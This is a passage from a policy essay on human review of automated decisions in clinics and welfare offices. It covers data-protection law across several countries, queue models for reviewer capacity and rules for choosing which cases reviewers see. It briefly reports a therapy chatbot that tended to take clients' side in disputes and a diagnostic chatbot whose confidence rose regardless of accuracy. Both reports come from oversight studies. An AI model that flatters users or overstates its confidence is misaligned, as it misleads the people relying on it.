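Requiring a doctor's approval by law also creates inequality where doctors are scarce, because people near a hospital get both the software and the doctor, while people in a remote district get neither. An emergency physician makes this case in the Los Angeles Times article *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026), arguing that cost and shortages leave many Americans with a choice between AI and nothing. The physician had an interest in this conclusion, having recently joined a company that uses AI to widen access to medicine. But Kruk and colleagues estimate that 3.6 million people a year die of treatable conditions without using the health system, which suggests that the problem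 is real and much larger outside the United States.

Another emergency physician draws the opposite conclusion from a similar patient. MS NOW's *Letting AI process refills is the wrong solution to a pressing problem* describes a woman in her sixties who came to the emergency room at 11 p.m. because she had run out of blood pressure medicine. She had taken it successfully for five years, but her own doctor couldn't see her for weeks. She waited four hours and paid many times the cost of an ordinary visit. The physician thinks that Utah's automated renewals would mean giving up on improving access and would weaken the relationship between doctor and patient.

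That relationship was of little use to the woman that night, and an automated renewal might have saved her the trip. The physician's argument is more convincing about the long term. Once software renews the prescriptions, the state may be under less pressure to pay for enough doctors. But banning the software to keep up that pressure would put the burden on the woman.

Equality is therefore a weak reason to require human approval when nobody is available to give it, but a good reason to give poor and rich people the same right to reach a person about the same kind of decision. If a ministry keeps a doctor's check in the capital but removes it in the villages, it should have to explain why the check is worth having in one place and not the other. If the only reason is that the villages have no doctors, the ministry should treat the arrangement as temporary.

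### Whether mandatory review is practical

Some legal scholars argue that a rule requiring human review is impractical where experts are scarce. A reviewer needs medical expertise to catch a medical error, but clinics use medical software because they have no such expert. The scholars add that the right to health covers access to care as well as its quality, so a state can't satisfy it by making care safe if people can't get it. They would have the state oversee the software instead of the clinic, by certifying and regulating it before clinics could use it. They base this on the human right to science, which entitles everyone to benefit from scientific progress. As they interpret it, states must give people access to useful applications, ensure they are safe, and provide a remedy for any harm.

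Brown and Yamoah argue that every autonomous diagnostic system, even in poor clinics, must at least let a person review and override its results. Before signing a contract, a health ministry should ask whether a patient or clinician can stop the software's output from taking effect until a person has looked at it. If not, Brown and Yamoah would reject the system however accurate it is.

They are not entirely consistent about what this requires. In one passage they say that human review should be mandatory to remedy unreviewed outputs, but the principle they set out calls for review when a patient or clinician requests it. These are very different demands for a clinic without a doctor. A distant doctor might be able to review 69 images from a round of screening, but probably not all 10,000.

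If override means review on request, the two positions are compatible, because a state can certify the software and still require every clinic to offer a way to reach a person. Each measure also covers a gap in the other. Certifying the software won't reveal that one clinic's X-ray machine has started to produce poor images, and patients who have no idea that anything is wrong won't ask for a review.

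Both measures need institutions that may not exist. Brown and Yamoah report that by 2024 only seven African countries had drafted national AI strategies and none had introduced formal AI regulation. A country without enough radiologists may also lack people who can test software. The shortage of testers should be easier to fix, since one competent regulator can serve every clinic in a country and neighbouring countries could share one. The override requires someone to be available whenever a patient asks. Brown and Yamoah leave its feasibility in poor clinics to future research and describe their principles as hypotheses.

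People who know these shortages well also disagree about what they imply for human oversight. Pakenham-Walsh quotes Abulibdeh and colleagues as saying that in many poorer countries, oversight that relies on continuous human availability is "structurally unrealistic and possibly risk-enhancing". A writer who grew up in rural Bangladesh argues in Prothom Alo's *Doctors can't be replaced* that the doctor should remain the final authority, although the country has about 0.7 physicians per 1,000 people and is short of more than 90,000 doctors. The writer wants software that shows its uncertainty and lets doctors challenge its output. This is sensible for clinics that have a doctor, but it offers little to patients who will never see one.

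A staff shortage can justify giving people a service without human review, but it seldom justifies taking something away from them without it. If a clinic has nobody to read an X-ray, insisting on a human reader means that the patient goes without screening. A welfare office with nobody to review a cancellation, however, can keep paying the benefit until somebody is free.

### Oversight that only reassures

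A promise of human oversight can also do harm by making a bad system look acceptable. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate their products' environmental benefits. They quote the scholar Ben Green, who charged in 2022 that oversight policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

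Suppose a minister would reject software that gets 10 per cent of cases wrong, but approves it because officials promise that reviewers will catch nine mistakes in ten. In an office with 2,000 cases a day, the minister expects 20 of the 200 daily errors to get through. If the reviewers catch only two in ten, 160 will get through. A test might still show that the reviewers help, because they remove 40 errors a day, but the minister would not have approved the software without the promise.

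It is hard to prove that this happens often, since nobody can observe what agencies would have bought if they couldn't have promised a reviewer. Wilson and colleagues analyse the language people use about oversight and offer no new measurements. But the incentive is clear where legal protections cover only fully automated decisions, because an agency can avoid them by adding a reviewer who does very little.

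Supporters of human review could fairly respond that agencies should strengthen weak oversight by giving reviewers more time and better training. An agency might also use Green's charge as an excuse to dismiss its reviewers and keep the flawed software. Green's remedy guards against this by requiring the agency to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the case through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval.

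This would be a lot of work for a small ministry, but the ministry would have to do it only once for each system instead of 2,000 times a day. Until it has evidence about how many errors its own reviewers catch, it should ask the minister to approve the software on the assumption that they will catch none.

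## Checking what the law requires

The law may require a ministry to keep human reviewers even if the minister concludes that they add nothing. Many countries' data protection laws restrict the decisions that software can make alone, in clinics, schools and welfare offices as well as in banks. Several of these laws resemble Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

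An official therefore needs to work out whether a decision is solely automated, whether its effects are serious enough for the law to apply, when a person must review it, and who that person may be. Other laws may add requirements. Utah, for instance, had to suspend some professional licensing rules for its prescription pilot.

### Is the decision solely automated?

The word "solely" in Article 22 creates a loophole. If a clerk clicks "approve" on each refusal, the agency can argue that a person made the decision and that the article does not apply. A clerk who approves 2,000 refusals in an eight-hour day has only about 14 seconds for each, yet the claimant may lose the right to ask for human intervention that they would have had under full automation.

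Some official descriptions make the rule look easy to avoid. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, a guide from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes processing as automated when it happens "without human intervention". On a literal reading, a single click by a staff member would be enough to escape the rule.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), narrowed the loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the applicant had a poor score. The CJEU ruled that the score is itself an automated decision if it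 plays a "determining role" in whether the lender grants the loan. If the score had not counted as a decision, the woman could not have obtained an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have been treated as the decision-maker and the lender generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Public services often work the same way, with a supplier producing a score and an agency acting on it. After this ruling, calling the software "decision support" is unlikely to protect an agency whose staff nearly always follow the score. The court did not say how often staff can follow it before the ruling applies. Its reasoning also depended partly on the score coming from a separate company, so it is less clear how the ruling applies to an agency that runs its own software.

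The better evidence of whether reviewers are rubber-stamping is what they look at and what they do when the software is wrong. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because a careful caseworker should nearly always agree with software that is nearly always right.

Courts and regulators have begun to ask for evidence that people have a real say in automated decisions. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber in a case about deactivated driver accounts, because the company had not shown that its staff's involvement was more than symbolic. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

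Kenya's regulator takes a similar approach. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats a decision as automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". When somebody contests a decision, the reviewer must have the authority to reverse or modify it. In the note's example of a refused insurance claim, a qualified reviewer has to examine the claim afresh. Formal authority is not enough if managers discourage staff from using it, as some did in Poland's employment offices.

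Britain's version of the GDPR, which keeps the title *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, also uses the phrase "meaningful human involvement". Ministers can make regulations specifying what qualifies, so a future government could close the loophole or widen it.

### Are the effects serious enough?

Stopping a benefit has a legal effect, while a tutoring program's hint almost certainly has no effect serious enough to count. A low X-ray score that sends a patient home is harder to classify. However, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner lists healthcare, education and access to public services as areas where decisions can significantly affect people, and one of its examples is a public hospital whose software automatically defers patients it ranks as low priority. A clinic that sends people home because of a score should probably assume that the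 rule applies.

Legal limits on automated decisions can apply to favourable decisions too. Suppose a welfare office lets software approve claims but sends every possible refusal to a caseworker. This may be a sensible use of scarce staff, but an automatic approval still has a legal effect. The office should check that it is legally allowed to automate approvals, even though few successful claimants will complain.

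South Africa's rule is narrower in one respect. Section 71 of the *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* (POPIA) covers only automated processing intended to profile characteristics such as a person's health, reliability or creditworthiness. It probably covers an estimate of a household's poverty, but may not cover a simple check of a claimant's age.

### When must a person review the case?

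The CJEU describes Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody objects. By default, a person must be involved before a serious decision takes effect. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on the affected person's explicit consent, or authorised by a law with suitable safeguards.

Public services will usually need such a law. Applying for a food ration is not normally a contract, and people who need food cannot easily refuse consent. Kenya's regulator considers consent inappropriate where there is a significant imbalance of power, or where people would have to agree to get a service.

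Under the CJEU's ruling, a law that authorises automated decisions must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the outcome. Agencies can then review decisions only on request, which takes far fewer staff. If a proper review takes ten minutes, reviewing 2,000 decisions a day takes about 333 hours, or the full working day of 42 people. If one person in 20 asks for a review, the reviews take about 17 hours, or the full working day of two people plus a little overtime. An agency that cannot review every case properly should therefore seek legal authority to automate openly. This is more honest than hiring a few clerks to approve everything, and it leaves claimants with rights they can use.

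Clinics and schools face further limits under the GDPR. An automated decision may use health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both require safeguards. Automated decisions should also not concern children, according to the regulation's introductory text. That text isn't binding by itself, but it gives schools a good reason to keep a person involved in final grades and exclusions.

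**Kenya** has similar exceptions in section 35 of its *Data Protection Act*. An organisation that makes a serious decision solely by automated means must tell the person in writing as soon as reasonably practicable. The person can then ask it to reconsider, or to make a new decision that is not solely automated. The Social Health Authority's estimates of household income would probably fall under this section if nobody reviews them.

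The regulator's guidance is less clear about whether a person must review a decision before it takes effect. Under the guidance, organisations should not make significant decisions solely by automated means, and the Act's exceptions are not repeated. But the failures listed in the hospital example are that the patient was not told about the AI, could not see the data and reasoning, and could not request human review. This suggests review on request might be enough if the hospital fits one of the exceptions.

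A Kenyan ministry that has permission to use personal data does not automatically have permission to automate a decision. The guidance accepts public interest as grounds for using personal data to assess eligibility for benefits, but section 35 still applies to the decision itself. For high-risk uses, the ministry must also submit an impact assessment 60 days before it starts, so it needs to begin the legal work well before the launch.

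In **Nigeria**, section 37 of the *Nigeria Data Protection Act, 2023* gives people the right to obtain human intervention in an automated decision, to express their view and to contest the decision. The exceptions are much the same as in the GDPR.

**South Africa**'s Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA) does not mention a human reviewer. An organisation that relies on the Act's contract exception and has not granted the person's request may have to let them make representations and tell them enough about the system's "underlying logic" to do so. Public bodies are more likely to rely on a law or code of conduct, which must specify its own safeguards. *Automated Decision-Making and the Right to an Explanation Under POPIA* points out that the Act contains no explicit right to an explanation, which makes a decision harder to contest.

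**Brazil** lets people request a review of any solely automated decision that affects their interests, under Article 20 of its data protection law, the LGPD. This covers more decisions than the European rule, but the review may be less useful. An earlier version guaranteed a human reviewer, but the president vetoed that part and Congress upheld the veto on 2 October 2019. The state technology company Serpro explained in *Congresso aprecia veto ao artigo 20 da LGPD* (2019) that another machine could now carry out the review. If it uses the same data and rules, it will probably repeat any mistake. Someone wrongly refused a pension by INSS may therefore do better with an ordinary benefit appeal.

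**India**'s Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no equivalent of Article 22, but it requires organisations to ensure that personal data is complete, accurate and consistent if they are likely to use it in a decision about someone. That duty might have helped Bismillah Bee, whose family lost its ration because of another man's car, but the 2025 rules scheduled the Act's main duties to start only in May 2027. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) still discusses Indian data protection in terms of the 2023 Act and 2025 rules, but an official should check for later amendments. Indian courts can also intervene without a special rule on automation, as the Supreme Court did over Telangana's cancelled ration cards.

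**Britain** now allows most automated decisions if people can get information about them, put their case, have a person intervene and contest the result. Decisions that use health data or other sensitive information are still more tightly restricted. These provisions were not yet fully in force in January 2026, but EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* now says they have replaced Article 22 in Britain.

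### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will apply even when a person makes the final decision. It covers high-risk systems, which include many used to decide eligibility for public benefits or to evaluate students. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. Agencies must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

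Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is that two people must normally confirm a match made by certain systems that identify people by their biometric data. Article 14 therefore comes closer to requiring a human on the loop, and a welfare office that complies with it could still break Article 22 of the GDPR.

The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that amendments in force since July delayed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The GDPR still applies in the meantime, so the delay does not permit agencies to automate.

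### Who may review the decision?

None of these data protection laws requires the reviewer to be a doctor, teacher or lawyer, or to work on site. The GDPR and Nigeria's Act both refer to human intervention "on the part of the controller", meaning the organisation responsible for the data. A rural clinic could probably meet this requirement by contracting a doctor in another city, as long as the doctor acts for the clinic and can change the result.

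Other rules may narrow the choice. In Kenya, only a healthcare provider, someone working under a provider's responsibility, or a person with a duty of professional secrecy may process health data. A clinic there couldn't simply pass X-rays to an office clerk who has no such duty. Licensing laws may also restrict who can diagnose or prescribe.

### International recommendations

UNESCO's 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* advises countries, as a general rule, not to hand life-and-death decisions to AI. It also calls for a human to make the final decision when its effects would be irreversible or hard to reverse. WHO's 2021 guidance on the ethics of AI for health says people should remain in control of medical decisions. Neither is binding, so a patient can't sue under either, but a funder could make compliance a condition of a grant.

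A strict reading of the requirement for human control would be hard to reconcile with WHO's own recommendation that software may replace human readers of chest X-rays, since a missed case of tuberculosis can be fatal. The conflict is smaller if control can mean deciding where to use the software, choosing the threshold and checking the results. UNESCO's text partly supports this reading, because it allows people to choose to cede control to AI in limited contexts. A ministry that relies on this reading should record who made that choice and why.

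| Instrument | Trigger | Form of review | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Before the decision, unless an exception applies; then normally on request | Challenge to the decision; regulator or court |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Similar effects, with no meaningful human involvement | On request; tighter limits for sensitive data | Representations and challenge |
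| EU AI Act, Article 14 (delayed) | High-risk AI system, even if a person decides | People able to monitor, override and stop it | Complaint to a national authority |
| Kenya, section 35 | Solely automated decision with legal or significant effects | Before the decision, unless an exception applies; then on request after written notice | Reconsideration or a new decision; regulator |
| Nigeria, section 37 | Solely automated decision with legal or similar significant effects | Before the decision, unless an exception applies; then on request | Challenge; compensation or damages |
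| South Africa, section 71 | Solely automated profiling with legal or substantial effects | No human reviewer specified where an exception applies | Representations in some contract cases; otherwise as the law or code provides |
| Brazil, Article 20 | Solely automated decision affecting a person's interests | On request, possibly by another machine | A review of the decision |
| India, 2023 Act | No specific rule on automated decisions | None | Correction of data; complaint to the data protection board; courts |
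| UNESCO, 2021 | Life-and-death or irreversible decisions | Final human decision | None |
| WHO ethics guidance, 2021 | Medical decisions | People remain in control | None |

### Who enforces the rules?

A right to review is of little use unless someone enforces it. Brown and Yamoah report that most African countries have no dedicated AI regulator and oversee medical AI through general data protection law or rules for conventional medical devices. The African Union endorsed a continental AI strategy in 2024, but its first phase, in 2025 and 2026, focuses on setting up institutions and finding money. Many EU governments also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the AI Act.

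Data protection regulators can act even where there is no AI regulator. Kenya's can impose penalties and order an organisation to stop using data unlawfully. Nigeria's can do the same and order compensation, and people who suffer harm there can also sue for damages. But Nigeria's fines may not deter a ministry. The maximum for a major organisation is 10 million naira (several thousand dollars) or 2 per cent of annual gross revenue, whichever is higher, and a welfare ministry may have little revenue of its own. An order to stop, or many compensation claims, would probably deter it more.

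A regulator's powers also depend on whether it has the staff to investigate complaints. Before relying on a regulator as a safeguard, a funder should ask how many complaints about automated decisions it resolved last year, how long they took, and whether it has ever ruled against a public body. If the answers are discouraging, the funder can write into the grant agreement a right to be notified of automated decisions and to have a person review them. The agreement can also provide for an independent body to hear complaints, and allow payments to be suspended if the ministry ignores that body's findings.

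## Designing review that the available staff can carry out

A law can require human review, but the agency still has to find people to do it. Suppose a welfare office receives 2,000 cases a day and a careful review takes six minutes. Ten reviewers with six productive hours each can review 600 cases a day. The office would need 34 reviewers to cover all 2,000. With ten, it can review 30 per cent of the cases, cut each review to 1.8 minutes, or let the queue grow by 1,400 cases a day.

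### Hurried reviews and growing queues

Hurrying seems the worst choice, but that depends on how reviewers use their time. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model work that people check after software has done a first version. They assume that the early minutes of a review catch the most errors and that some errors escape however long the reviewer looks. Applied to the share of errors missed after t minutes, their formula is:

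share missed = m + (1 − m)e^(−κt)

Here m is the share of errors that no amount of checking would reveal, and κ is the reviewer's skill. Suppose the software gets 100 of the 2,000 cases wrong, m is 30 per cent, and a six-minute review catches 60 per cent of errors. A 1.8-minute review would then catch 31 per cent. The team would catch 31 errors by spending 1.8 minutes on every case, but only 18 by spending six minutes on each of 600 cases chosen at random.

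The result reverses if reviewers spend the first 90 seconds opening the file and reading the claim. Hurried reviewers would then catch only about nine errors, and they would have 2,000 chances to change a right answer to a wrong one, instead of 600. The curve is an assumption, so an office should time its own reviewers on cases with known answers before setting a daily target.

The effects of letting the queue grow are easier to judge. After 20 working days, 28,000 people would be in the queue, and a new claimant would wait about 47 working days.

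Such a delay can do more harm than the errors. Suppose 700 of every 1,000 claimants are entitled to a benefit, the software would wrongly refuse 35 of them, and reviewers catch 21 of those mistakes. If each mistake would have cost a family a year's benefit, the reviewers save about 7,700 days of benefit. But if the office pays nobody until a reviewer has approved the claim, the 665 families the software would have paid at once each lose a day's benefit for every day they wait. After about 11 days, entitled families as a group lose more from the wait than they gain from the review. An office that sent all 2,000 cases to ten reviewers would reach that point within its first week. Backdated payments would reduce the loss but wouldn't help a family buy food while it waits.

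### Why waits rise before the reviewers are full

Queues form even when reviewers can, on average, keep up. Cases arrive in bursts, and a reviewer can't save a quiet half-hour on Monday for a busy one on Tuesday. The formula that Bartolucci and Vivo use, a standard result in the mathematics of queues, gives the average wait before a review begins:

average wait = load/(1 − load) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time

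Load is the share of the reviewer's time that incoming work takes up, and c² measures how much reviews vary in length. The table applies the formula to one doctor who reads X-rays for several rural clinics, spends an average of six minutes on each, and works six hours a day. It sets c² at 1, which means some images take much longer than others.

| Images a day | Load | Average wait in working time |
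|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 48 | 80% | 24 minutes |
| 54 | 90% | 54 minutes |
| 57 | 95% | 1 hour 54 minutes |
| 59 | 98% | 5 hours 54 minutes |

With 48 images a day, most patients could wait at the clinic for the result, but with 59, most would have gone home before it was ready, and some would not come back. Because just eleven more images would cause this delay, patients will leave without an answer if a ministry plans to use every minute of a doctor's time.

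Cases wait much less when reviewers share one queue than when each has a separate caseload. At 95 per cent load, a case would wait about ten minutes if ten reviewers shared a queue, and nearly two hours if each had their own. The team still needs spare capacity to cover absences. If the office refers 570 cases a day and one of the ten reviewers is ill for a week, a backlog of 150 builds up, which the full team clears in five working days. At 590 cases a day, the same absence creates a backlog of 250, which takes 25 days to clear.

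*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes capping reviewers' total time in each period, for instance at 100 hours a week, and carrying unfinished cases forward. It caps hours because a daily quota of cases would force reviewers to rush when cases were harder than expected. The cap protects the quality of each review but does not shorten the wait for people in the queue, so the office also needs a rule for when to add staff or refer fewer cases.

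Without a cap, reviewers may decide for themselves to check less. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, it is rational for a busy reviewer to let more low- and medium-risk outputs through unchecked, so scrutiny falls when the office is under the most pressure. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) raises the possibility that reviewers also become less accurate as the backlog grows, but leaves it for future research.

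### Choosing which cases a person sees

If reviewers can see only some of the cases, the office needs a rule for picking them, and under any rule some errors will be in cases the reviewers don't see.

Picking cases **by stakes** sends the largest or least reversible decisions to a person. Each correction then matters more, but reviewers don't find more errors than they would by picking cases at random. If the software is equally accurate on large and small claims, the 600 cases with the highest stakes contain 30 of the 100 errors, the same as 600 chosen at random. Officials may also misjudge the stakes, for example by treating a cut of $5 a month as trivial when it can matter a great deal to a family living on $60.

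Choosing cases **by uncertainty** sends reviewers the ones in which the software is least confident. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes how to match the number of referrals to the staff available. When reviewers can't keep up, the system tolerates a higher error rate and refers fewer cases. This controls the queue, but makes a claimant's chance of reaching a person depend on how many reviewers are working that day.

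The most worrying errors are those the software makes with confidence, because a rule that refers only uncertain cases to staff will miss them. Such a rule would not have helped the rickshaw puller's widow in Telangana if the software had been certain that he and the car owner were the same man. Confidence can be a poor guide to accuracy. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) analysed 98 patients' conversations with AMIE, a Google chatbot that asks about symptoms and suggests diagnoses. The model grew more confident as a conversation went on, whether or not it was right, and greater confidence did not go with greater accuracy. The analysis was exploratory and the sample small, but an office should check for the same problem before it relies on a confidence score.

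A separate program may be better at spotting problems. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes a coaching chatbot whose conversations a second language model scores for quality. Clinicians confirmed problems about four times as often in the conversations it flagged as in the others. If the welfare office had flags with the same four-to-one ratio and referred 600 cases, those cases would contain about 63 of the 100 errors, and reviewers would catch about 38. The other 37 would never reach a reviewer. If the office had so few reviewers that it could refer only 100 cases, those cases would contain only about 17 of the errors.

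Referring uncertain cases to staff can also slow the service for people with unusual circumstances. In GovInsider's *The human-review queue is the next digital divide*, the mathematics educator Roney Lima do Nascimento writes that people with variable incomes, mixed documents or non-standard addresses may get no answer at all, rather than a wrong one, because their cases sit in the human queue. His example is a system in Gipuzkoa, Spain, that sorts incoming administrative documents. It routes the clear ones automatically, asks an officer to approve the less certain ones with one click, and leaves the rest to the usual manual process. The design is sensible, but the average time could fall even if the manual cases took longer than before.

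Picking **by direction** means that approvals take effect automatically and a person reviews refusals. This suits benefits well because it removes the wait for the 665 families in the earlier example. But it misses harm in cases that count as approvals, such as a claimant who gets $40 a month instead of $100, so the office should treat any award below the amount claimed as a partial refusal. The rule is also impractical where most results are negative, as in tuberculosis screening.

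Review **on request** finds errors that people notice, but not ones like the missed tuberculosis cases, which they have no reason to suspect.

Workers who meet the person can refer for review some of the errors that software makes with high confidence. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* includes a case study of software for prostate scans that sends uncertain images to manual review. Its users must also pass a case to a radiologist if the result doesn't seem to fit the scan. A welfare clerk could have the same power to refer a case, for example when a man recorded as owning a car arrives on a borrowed bicycle.

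Since the rules miss different errors, the office should combine them. It could divide its 60 hours of reviewing a day like this:

| Use of reviewers' time | Cases | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping or cutting a benefit that someone already receives | 100 | 6 | 10 |
| Refusals that the software or a clerk has flagged as doubtful | 200 | 6 | 20 |
| Random cases, including ones the software is sure about | 50 | 6 | 5 |
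| Appeals | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Kept free for absences and difficult cases | | | 10 |

The numbers are illustrative, but an office that can't fill in such a table has not yet designed its review. If more than 100 proposed benefit cuts arrive in a day, the extra ones can wait while the office keeps paying those benefits.

### What a reviewer needs

Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, from a collaboration between Duke Health and the Dutch medical centre Erasmus MC. They name four conditions for human judgement to protect patients: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and the practical ability to intervene. They base these conditions on argument rather than a trial, but each is easy to check in a clinic.

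A nurse who reviews low X-ray scores, for example, needs to know which patients the software tends to miss, such as people with HIV. Her rota has to include time for review, or she will do it between patients. She must be able to order a sputum test without a doctor's signature, and the clinic must have test cartridges in stock. Without cartridges, her disagreement with the software changes nothing, even if the ministry has paid to meet the other conditions.

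*Rethinking the Loop*, a report on public benefits in the United States (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), recommends showing staff the information that the claimant entered, as well as the system's interpretation of it, so that they have something to check the output against. The report also cites research in which people were less swayed by wrong advice if they made their own judgement before seeing it. An office could ask reviewers to record a provisional decision before they see the system's output. This takes longer, so it suits decisions to cut benefits better than routine claims.

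Reviewers may not use the authority they have, as in Poland's employment offices. *Redefining intelligence*, a study of algorithms in public healthcare, draws on research in policing and criminal justice to argue that this is common. Managers can make the problem worse by rewarding speed or, as in Telangana, by asking for reasons only when someone disagrees with the software. If the office wants reasons, it should ask for a short one whether or not the reviewer agrees with the software.

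*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends that institutions specify who carries out each review, when, with what information and authority, and how they record it. A funder can ask for this on one page, along with the names of the people on next week's rota.

### Who can review where there are no experts

Some reviews need a specialist, but others only need someone who can check a fact. It helps to separate the two kinds before deciding that the available staff can't do the reviews.

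Nurses can judge whether an image is clear, whether the program has the right patient, and whether someone with a reassuring result looks seriously ill. They can't reliably correct a reading they were never trained to make. Brodeur and colleagues mention one company, Hippocratic AI, whose chatbots hand conversations over to nurses, but those chatbots do only low-risk, non-diagnostic work.

**A remote specialist** can correct readings for many clinics. If six clinics each send eight doubtful images a day, one doctor has 48 to read, and each image waits 24 minutes on average. Each clinic also needs a rule for days when its connection fails. For a doubtful X-ray, the safe rule is to take a sputum sample anyway. Some services require faster answers. The health company Alan requires a physician to rate each of its chatbot's replies within 15 minutes, which would be hard to manage at 95 per cent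 load.

**Trained community workers** can find out things that are missing from the software's data and that a distant expert wouldn't know, such as whether a family owns a car, whether a pensioner is alive, or whether a patient has understood the advice. They are probably the best reviewers for errors in records and among the worst for errors in medical reasoning. They may live near the people they assess, so they should report facts and leave the decision to someone else, which reduces the room for favouritism.

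Evidence on how well nurses and community workers check software's output appears scarce, so an agency that relies on them should measure how many errors they catch.

### Live supervision and monitoring at scale

The study of Google's chatbot AMIE used about the strictest supervision possible. Brodeur and colleagues recruited patients at a Boston primary care practice between April and November 2025. Each patient chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment, while a physician watched the whole conversation through a video call and shared screen. The physician had to stop the chat if anyone was at immediate risk of harm, if the conversation seriously distressed the patient or could cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. Afterwards the physician talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

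The supervisors stopped none of the 100 completed conversations. They added something in three, once to correct the chatbot when it said that a past operation was still to come. This is reassuring, but zero stops in 100 conversations is statistically consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent, or about 60 stops a day in a service that handles 2,000 conversations daily. The study also excluded pregnant patients, emergencies and mental health complaints, and Google's parent company paid for it.

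The supervision kept some people out because patients had to share a screen, which required a laptop or desktop computer. Even among those enrolled, about 7 per cent dropped out because of problems with their devices. In a country where most people have only a phone, the same safeguard would exclude most of the patients it was meant to protect. Supervision of this kind makes sense for a system's first hundred patients, but it can't solve a shortage of doctors because every conversation still occupies a physician.

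Supervising a chatbot by reading its conversations afterwards could take many reviewers. Scult and colleagues describe a coaching chatbot that the US company Grow Therapy offers to people between sessions with their therapists. People had 352,649 conversations with it over about ten months, or more than 1,100 a day. Even at six minutes each, reading them all would take about 19 full-time reviewers. Citing research on vigilance, Scult and colleagues add that people struggle to watch for rare events for more than 30 minutes.

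The company uses three layers of oversight instead.

- Before release, psychologists set limits on what the chatbot may do, such as never adjusting a treatment plan, and test it on simulated clients.
- During each conversation, a separate language model looks for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts. If the concern is serious, the system pauses the chat, shows a crisis line and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access.
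- Afterwards, software scores every conversation. Clinicians read the safety alerts, more of the low-scoring and unusually long conversations, and a random sample of those without a flag.

The clinicians found faults that no one would have seen in a single conversation. The system was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, so the company adjusted the threshold. The chatbot also tended to take the client's side in personal disputes, partly because it remembered so much of what the client had said. The company therefore shortened the chatbot's memory.

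That is a good argument for having reviewers look for patterns instead of approving messages. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show that clients were safer than they would have been if clinicians had read every message. Three of the five authors also work for the company, and a fourth advises it. Every client had a therapist to receive the alerts. A ministry that copied the software would also need people to answer the alerts, and they would cost more than the software.

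### An appeal that people can use

The notice has to state what people would need to disprove. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban report that benefit notices in the United States are often confusing, contradictory or vague, and that asking for clarification can take several trips to an office or hours on the phone. A useful notice might read: "Our records show that you own a car with this registration number. If it is not yours, tell us by 30 June. Your ration will continue until a person has decided." The notice should be in the claimant's language, and someone should read it aloud if the claimant can't read.

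People also need a way to reply without a smartphone. They could phone, text, or speak to a clerk at the ration shop or clinic they already visit. A relative or community worker should be able to appeal for them. The clerk can give them a numbered receipt, which makes it harder for the office to lose the case.

Deadlines usually bind only the claimant. The office needs one too, with a consequence for missing it. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest that agencies consider presuming in the claimant's favour when they can't provide timely oversight. Nascimento similarly argues that adverse consequences should normally pause until the review has taken place.

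Some people will appeal just to keep the money coming, and a finance ministry could object to that, but the cost of paying people during appeals depends mainly on how slowly the office works. If the office receives 30 appeals a day and decides each one in ten working days, it pays about 300 families with undecided cases. If it takes 60 working days, it pays 1,800. Delay therefore costs the office money, and only the office can shorten it. For new claims, where paying everyone who appeals might be unaffordable, a small emergency payment would be a reasonable compromise.

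The reviewer must be able to reverse the decision, including for reasons the software didn't consider. According to Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, hearing officers often defer to the algorithm, or have no other criteria to use because the algorithm has replaced the earlier ones. The office should therefore give reviewers the entitlement rule as well as the score. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* makes a related point about clinics, where a right to refuse AI means little unless the patient has a reasonable alternative. When an appeal succeeds, the office should also correct the record that caused the mistake. Otherwise the software may stop the same family's ration again the next month.

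### Signs that review is only nominal

An auditor can look for nominal review with four measures, each of which can mislead if used alone.

| Measure | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
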